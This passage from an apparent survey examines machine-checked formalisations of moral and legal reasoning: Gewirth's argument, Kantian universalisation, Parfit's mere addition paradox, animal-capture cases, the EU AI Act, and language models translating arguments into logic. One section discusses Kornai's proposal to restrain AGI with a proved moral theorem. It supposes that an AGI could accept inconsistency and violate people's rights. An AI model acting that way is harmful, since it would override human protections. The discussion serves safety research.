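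Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending the argument, likewise describes the principle as rationally necessary for any agent. On this reading, the argument shows that rational agents must accept that all agents have rights, which is weaker than showing that all agents have rights. In *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012), Beyleveld notes that Gewirth's claim has met with widespread scepticism, but does not try to defend it.

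The formalization gives this reply less support than it seems to. Comments in the Isabelle file, *Theory GewirthArgument* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, describe the move from "I" to everyone as purely logical, with no universal moral principle involved. However, the axiom about "seeking the good" covers every agent in every context, so it already contains the moral principle that, from my point of view, whatever is necessarily good for you ought to be the case. If the axiom covered only the speaker's own good, the proof would reach the file's weaker theorem, that each agent has to claim the right for itself, but not the stronger one added in 2019, that each agent has to grant the right to all the others.

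### Kornai's proposal for artificial general intelligence

In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), András Kornai proposes using Gewirth's principle to restrain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as autonomous and rational as people. No AGI, whatever its goals, can square the circle with ruler and compass, because a theorem rules it out. Kornai hopes that a theorem could similarly bind AGI to respect freedom and well-being, if someone can formally show that Gewirth's argument is conclusive.

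The comparison is imperfect because an AGI cannot square the circle, but it could violate people's rights if it accepted being inconsistent. Kornai acknowledges that inconsistency is a fairly minor consequence, since people often live with contradictions. Kornai also warns that an AGI might not recognize humans as purposive agents, and that any guarantee depends on the reliability of the logic behind it.

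Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe their work as a first step towards assessing the proposal. Their proof shows that the conclusion follows from the listed axioms. But the axiom "seeking the good" does not follow from the logic alone, so a system could reject it, or apply it only to its own good, without contradicting itself. Kornai's condition therefore remains unmet. Kornai has continued the programme in *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023), which proposes implementing Gewirth's ethics with hybrid theorem provers in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

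### Kant's universal law

Immanuel Kant also tried to derive morality from reason. His Formula of Universal Law tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds this formula as an axiom to the existing Isabelle encoding of Carmo–Jones logic. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's interpretation, in which a principle is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone adopted it. For example, if everyone short of cash made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop lending.

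Kant calls such a principle a maxim. Singh represents it as a triple of circumstances C, act A and goal G, and defines the rest as follows:

- An agent wills the maxim if the agent does A whenever C holds.
- The maxim is effective if G comes about exactly when the agent wills it.
- The maxim is not universalizable if it becomes ineffective when everyone wills it.
- A well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

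Experiments showed the need to restrict the axiom to well-formed maxims. Without the restriction, maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" led to a contradiction. With it, Nitpick found a model. Isabelle then proved that lying is prohibited, assuming that nobody believes a statement that everyone lies about. It also proved that lying to a murderer who conceals his intentions is permissible, and that joking is permissible because a joke works even if nobody believes it.

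Singh tested the system, Carmo–Jones logic alone and a 1976 formalization by Moshe Kroy for eight properties that a Kantian theory should have. For example, the theory should never produce contradictory obligations, and it should be able to prohibit both acts that depend on a convention, such as promising, and natural acts, such as killing. Carmo–Jones logic alone passed none of the tests, Kroy's version passed two and Singh's passed all eight.

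The tests do not detect a problem with the definition of "well formed". Singh wants to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, but the printed formula is ∀w(¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A s))w, where s is the agent. This requires C to be true, G to be false and the agent not to do A at every world. The agent then never wills the maxim, so the condition "when everyone wills it" is never met, and the maxim trivially counts as not universalizable. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, including harmless ones. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the proof about joking can succeed only because its assumptions contradict one another. None of the eight tests, as listed, checks whether the system permits an innocent act.

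Olson (April 2026) uses the Formula of the Universal Law Logic in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*. Singh treats a maxim as effective when willing it and reaching the goal coincide. Olson argues that effectiveness is about causes, because someone who acts for a purpose regards the action as bringing that purpose about. Under Olson's test, a maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows from supposing that an agent wills both the maxim and a world where everyone with the same purpose acts on it. For example, Karli makes Jan a false promise to get travel money. In a world where everyone does this, nobody believes promises, so Karli wills both that her promise gets her the money and that it does not.

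The new logic also distinguishes two kinds of duty. False promising and murdering a rival for a job defeat the maxim's own purpose, which gives strict duties not to do them. Never helping anyone undermines being alive, which willing requires, since everyone needs help at some point. This gives a looser duty to help sometimes. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims because people could tailor the circumstances to get the verdict they want.

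Olson proves the three cases by hand, and the results depend heavily on the background facts. One of these is that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. A single false promise would then make honest promises fail the test too. Olson recognizes that practices like promising survive occasional abuse, and plans to add quantifiers such as "most". The system also takes the description of an action as given, so a murder described as "destroying a collection of cells" might pass the test.

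### Parfit and the transitivity of "better than"

The philosopher Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion is a problem for the view that the best population is the one with the most total well-being. On that view, for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, a much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. Parent and Benzmüller use system E, which ranks worlds from better to worse, to encode a smaller version called the mere addition paradox. Everyone in population A has an excellent life. Population A⁺ adds some people whose lives are worse but still worth living. Population B is as large as A⁺, and everyone in it is equally well off, slightly above the average in A⁺ but below the level in A. Three judgements seem plausible:

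- A is strictly better than B.
- A⁺ is at least as good as A, because adding worthwhile lives does not make things worse.
- B is strictly better than A⁺, because its average is higher and its distribution more equal.

If "better than" is transitive, the last two judgements imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the first. The encoding expresses these comparisons as permissions and obligations. One population is at least as good as another if it is permitted given that one of the two exists, and strictly better if the other is also forbidden.

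Larry Temkin and others have responded to the paradox by rejecting transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller tested weaker conditions on the ranking of worlds instead. Quasi-transitivity requires only "strictly better than" to be transitive. Acyclicity rules out loops in which each world is strictly better than the next. An interval order allows for differences too small to notice, so a can be as good as b, and b as good as c, without a being as good as c. The results depend partly on the definition of the best worlds:

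| Condition on the ranking | Best: at least as good as every alternative | Best: no alternative strictly better |
|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent |
| Transitive | contradictory | contradictory if there are finitely many worlds |
| Interval order | contradictory | contradictory |
| Quasi-transitive | consistent | contradictory if there are finitely many worlds |
| Acyclic | consistent | consistent |

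On the second definition, the three judgements are compatible with transitivity only if there is an endless sequence of B-worlds, each strictly better than the last. Sledgehammer found that the judgements contradict transitivity in models of up to seven worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand. They doubt that allowing such a sequence is a good solution, because everything is obligatory under a condition with no best worlds.

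They prefer to weaken transitivity, which they consider less extreme than giving it up, but this helps less than it seems to. If each population corresponds to a single world, A is strictly better than B and B is strictly better than A⁺, so quasi-transitivity makes A strictly better than A⁺, which contradicts the second judgement. Quasi-transitivity therefore helps only if at least one of the populations covers several worlds of different rank. Acyclicity works even with single worlds, provided that A and A⁺ are equally good, but "strictly better than" is then no longer transitive, which is close to Temkin's original proposal.

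## Property cases, the EU AI Act and language models

Courts also have to rank values, because a legal dispute often depends on which of two values matters more. In *Modelling Value-Oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2024) encode such rankings and use them to reconstruct disputes over captured animals. Lomfeld, a lawyer and legal philosopher, supplied the theory, which has four basic values (freedom, security, utility and equality) and eight more specific principles. For example, free will belongs to freedom, and stability belongs to security. A legal rule becomes a conditional ranking in which one principle outweighs another if certain facts hold.

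### A fox and a parrot

In *Pierson v. Post*, an American case from 1805, Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson. The majority reasoned that pursuit alone gives nobody a right to the animal and that physical possession creates legal certainty.

The encoding compares situations as better or worse. It recommends a ruling if the court makes that ruling in every situation better than the actual one. The proof runs roughly as follows:

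1. Pierson captured a wild animal. In such cases, stability for one party outweighs the will of the other.
2. Post pursued the fox, so he intended to have it. In every better situation, the court rules for Post exactly when some still better situation respects his will.
3. Pierson has the fox. In every better situation, the court rules for Pierson exactly when some still better situation secures stability for him.
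4. By the ranking in step 1, if some better situation respects Post's will, then some better situation secures stability for Pierson.
5. The court has to rule for one of them. If it ruled for Post in a better situation, steps 2 to 4 would make it rule for Pierson there too. It therefore rules for Pierson in every better situation.

Sledgehammer found a proof automatically. It also found one for Post after the researchers removed the premise that triggers the rule for wild animals and added that Post was a professional hunter and that, in hunting, efficiency and will together outweigh stability. They defend this ranking with the dissent's argument that hunters benefit the public by killing foxes, which damage farms. The prover confirms that each ruling follows from its ranking, but people have to choose the ranking, and the judges disagreed about it. A third proof covers *Conti v. ASPCA*,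 in which an animal charity reclaimed an escaped parrot from the man who had caught it. For domestic animals, the owner's reliance on its property and its responsibility for the animal outweigh the finder's possession.

Nitpick found models of Pierson's premises, but they are finite, and in a finite model no situation can be better than the actual one. If there were a better situation, the court would rule for somebody there, so by steps 2 and 3 a still better situation would exist, and so on without end. In Nitpick's models the recommendation to rule for Pierson is therefore trivially true, and so is a recommendation to rule for Post. The theorem is non-trivial only if there is an endless series of better and better situations, and Nitpick cannot find models of that kind.

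Benzmüller and colleagues encode legal rules as plain "if … then" statements. They acknowledge that realistic cases need a way to handle conflicts between rules, such as when one rule overrides another. Legislation is full of such exceptions, and it has other features that they could leave out of their small examples.

### What the AI Act would require of a logic

The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems, came into force in August 2024. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, a paper written with Benzmüller, identifies the kinds of expression that a formal version of the Act would have to represent:

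| Kind of expression | Example from the Act | Suggested logic | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation, prohibition, permission | High-risk systems must comply with the requirements | SDL | yes |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | A provider must correct or withdraw a system that does not comply | Carmo–Jones logic or system E | yes |
| Duties of particular agents | Providers must have a quality management system | logics of agency | in part |
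| Beliefs | A provider "has reason to consider" that a system does not comply | epistemic logic | no |
| Time | Importers must check a system before placing it on the market | temporal logic | no |
| Exceptions | Police may not use live biometric identification unless strictly necessary for certain aims | non-monotonic logic | no |
| Vagueness | "to the extent to which" | fuzzy logic | no |

These features often occur together. The provider's duty to correct a system, which the Act states in one sentence, depends on a belief, concerns a particular agent and arises from a violation. A logic for the whole Act would need to handle such combinations as well as each feature separately.

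Lawniczak encoded part of the EU AI Act's Article 5, which lists prohibited practices, first in SDL and then in Carmo–Jones logic. Lawniczak also used Carmo–Jones logic for two contrary-to-duty examples. In each case, Nitpick found a model, Sledgehammer proved the expected duties, and Nitpick refuted wrong ones.

The second contrary-to-duty example shows how much depends on the premises. Its four premises are that a high-risk system ought to conform to the Act; that if it does not conform, the importer ought to keep it off the market; that if it conforms, the importer ought not to keep it off the market; and that it does not conform. The third premise completes Chisholm's pattern, but the Act does not oblige importers to sell every system that conforms. In a note on a similar example, Lawniczak accepts that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not".

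This extra premise leads to a bad conclusion in Carmo–Jones logic, for the reason Kjos-Hanssen identified. Since the system ought to conform, it also ought to "conform or be on the market". By the third premise, it ought to "not conform or be on the market". The logic combines these two obligations if they are jointly possible, so the system ought to be on the market even though it breaks the law. Nitpick found a countermodel to this conclusion, but in that model it must be impossible for the system to be on the market.

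### Agents and infinite models

Most duties in the Act fall on a particular party, such as a provider, an importer or a public authority. Logics of agency express this with an operator read "a sees to it that F", where philosophers abbreviate "sees to it that" as STIT. In the version Lawniczak embedded, several worlds can belong to the same moment, and each agent's choice narrows them down. An agent sees to it that F if F is true in every world compatible with the agent's choice. The agent ought to see to it that F if F is true in every world that an ideal choice allows.

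Sledgehammer proved most of this logic's original axioms from the embedding, and Nitpick refuted none, but Nitpick could not find a model of the embedding. Lawniczak suggests that the logic has only infinite models, and three of its conditions on time do rule out finite ones:

- Every world has a later world.
- If v is later than w, and u is later than v, then u is later than w.
- No world is later than another world of the same moment, or than itself.

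Every world has a later one, and moving to later worlds never leads back to a world already visited, so there must be infinitely many worlds. When Lawniczak relaxed the third condition to let a world be later than itself, Nitpick found a model with a single world that is its own future, which makes little sense as a picture of time.

Paul Meder had already met the same obstacle in his master's thesis, with another temporal logic of agency, as Benzmüller and colleagues mention in the 2020 article. Needing an infinite model does not make the axioms contradictory. One can describe by hand a model in which all the axioms of Lawniczak's embedding are true. Its worlds are the natural numbers, "later" means "greater", and each agent has exactly one choice at each moment, which is also the ideal one. But users still cannot use Nitpick to show that the norms of any law written in this logic are consistent,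 or to find out why an expected duty does not follow.

Lawniczak therefore tried two simpler extensions of Carmo–Jones logic. The first has a separate obligation operator for each type of agent, such as providers and importers. Nitpick found models with at most two worlds, and the contrary-to-duty examples still worked. The second has one operator that takes the agent as an argument, so a rule can apply to all agents with a certain property. Nitpick found only a one-world model for it, and contrary-to-duty obligations caused difficulties.

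A one-world model is too small for any theory of duty. Nothing impossible is obligatory in Carmo–Jones logic, so no obligation can be violated in such a model. But the second extension also has larger models. One can be built from a two-world model of ordinary Carmo–Jones logic by giving every agent the same obligations and reading "a sees to it that F" as F. Nitpick's failure to find a larger model is therefore a limit of the search and does not show that the logic is unsuitable.

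### When the encoding differs from the law

The appendix of the AI Act study quotes the beginning of Article 5 next to its encoding, so a reader can compare them. Article 5(1)(c) prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, in which an AI system evaluates people over time and the score leads to unfavourable treatment. The encoded rule applies only if public authorities use the system, or someone uses it on their behalf. The quoted text has no such condition. There are similar differences in the two preceding paragraphs:

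| Paragraph | Quoted text | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | subliminal techniques |
| (a) and (b) | the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour | the purpose of distorting behaviour |
| (a) and (b) | significant harm | physical or psychological harm |
| (b) | vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation | vulnerability due to age or disability |
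| (c) | any user | public authorities |
| (c) | evaluation based on social behaviour or personality | evaluation of trustworthiness |

Several of the narrower conditions, including the one about public authorities, match the European Commission's 2021 draft, so the encoding probably follows that earlier version.

Suppose a private insurer scores people for a year on their behaviour in online forums and then refuses to insure those with low scores. The quoted text prohibits this if the refusal is disproportionate or unrelated to the context of the data. The encoded rule doesn't prohibit it, so a governor that relied on that rule could let the system operate. Nitpick would find a countermodel to the claim that the system is prohibited, and the countermodel would be correct for the formula, because the tools check only the encoding and not whether it matches the law.

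Lawniczak tested the encoding on an invented system. Sledgehammer proved the expected conclusion, and when the description of the system lacked a required fact, Nitpick found a counterexample. These tests show that the rules work as written, but they could not reveal that the rules omit private companies, because the same person wrote the rules and the tests from the same reading of the Act. Test cases from a lawyer who had seen only the final text of the Act would be more likely to reveal the omission.

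Benzmüller and colleagues rely on experts to try out and revise different readings of vague legal terms. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used this procedure on a philosophical argument for the existence of God, and had to settle what "necessary being" and "concrete being" meant before they could verify the proof. Later work aims to automate part of the search for interpretations.

This is a reasonable answer for a term like "significant harm". A team could encode it once with financial loss and once without, and compare which systems each version prohibits. But the procedure only helps if someone notices there is a choice to make. The condition about public authorities does not match the Act, and a team that believed it did would have no reason to vary it.

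### Language models as authors of the encoding

Much of this work is translating prose into formulas, which language models can now attempt. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, combine language models with Isabelle and use LogiKEy to vary the logic. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from others. They tested GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model on 103 examples, 47 of them from bioethics. They used four logics, which were KD, system E, Carmo–Jones logic and first-order logic, which has no operator for obligation.

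Each example has premises, a hypothesis and an explanation that should connect them. In one, a patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. The other premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment. The explanation is that the refusal is not an autonomous decision, so it no longer counts against treating the patient.

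The language model first translates all three parts into the chosen logic. The system checks that the syntax is correct and that the premises and explanation do not contradict each other. Isabelle then tries to prove the hypothesis. If the proof fails, the system sends the failed step back to the language model, which rewrites the explanation, up to three times. An example counts as a success if Isabelle eventually proves the hypothesis.

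With GPT-4o, the numbers of successes were:

| Domain | Examples | First-order logic | KD | System E | Carmo–Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Common sense | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Default reasoning | 17 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Necessity and obligation | 24 | 11 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| Bioethics | 47 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 39 |
| All | 103 | 41 | 80 | 53 | 77 |

GPT-4o with KD had the best overall result, 77.67%. With Carmo–Jones logic, it succeeded on only three fewer examples overall and on three more in bioethics. The DeepSeek model also did best with KD, with 79 successes, but had only 63 with Carmo–Jones logic. First-order logic did well on common sense and very badly on bioethics. It has no built-in link even between "you must" and "you may", so the model has to add every such principle as a separate premise.

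Syntax errors account for part of the difference between the models. GPT-4o made them in 1.9% of the examples with KD, and the DeepSeek model made them in 19.4% with Carmo–Jones logic. Successful runs took between 50 and 109 seconds on average, depending on the model and the logic, which is acceptable for drafting a theory but too slow for most decisions a machine makes while operating.

Both models date from 2024 and far stronger ones have replaced them, so these rates are a poor guide to what current systems can do. But a stronger model would not fix how the experiment measures success, because the language model may add premises to a failed proof until it succeeds. In the example of the feverish patient, GPT-4o's first repair with Carmo–Jones logic added that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. This principle is plausible, but whether it holds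 is the moral question at issue. A model could equally add that one must respect every refusal, and then prove that one ought not to give the treatment. Success therefore means that the final argument is valid, but its conclusion may still be wrong. Farjami and colleagues state that they make no moral claim about the cases and did not assess whether people would find the repairs natural. One could test how much the added premises contribute by giving the system each hypothesis and its opposite, and counting how often it "explains" both.

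KD's high score should also be interpreted with care, because KD is SDL, the logic that breaks down when someone violates a norm. None of the five domains is devoted to violated duties, so the experiment hardly tests this weakness. The KD encoding makes the weakness worse, because its only definition of validity is truth at every world. Suppose the premises are that a company ought to process data lawfully and that it has not done so. If the second premise is true at every world, it is also true at every acceptable world, so the company ought to process the data unlawfully. By axiom D, this contradicts the first premise. The system's consistency check would reject the example before Isabelle attempted a proof. Because the contradiction lies in the premises, a new explanation could not help. The example could pass the check only if the language model translated one of the premises as something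 else.
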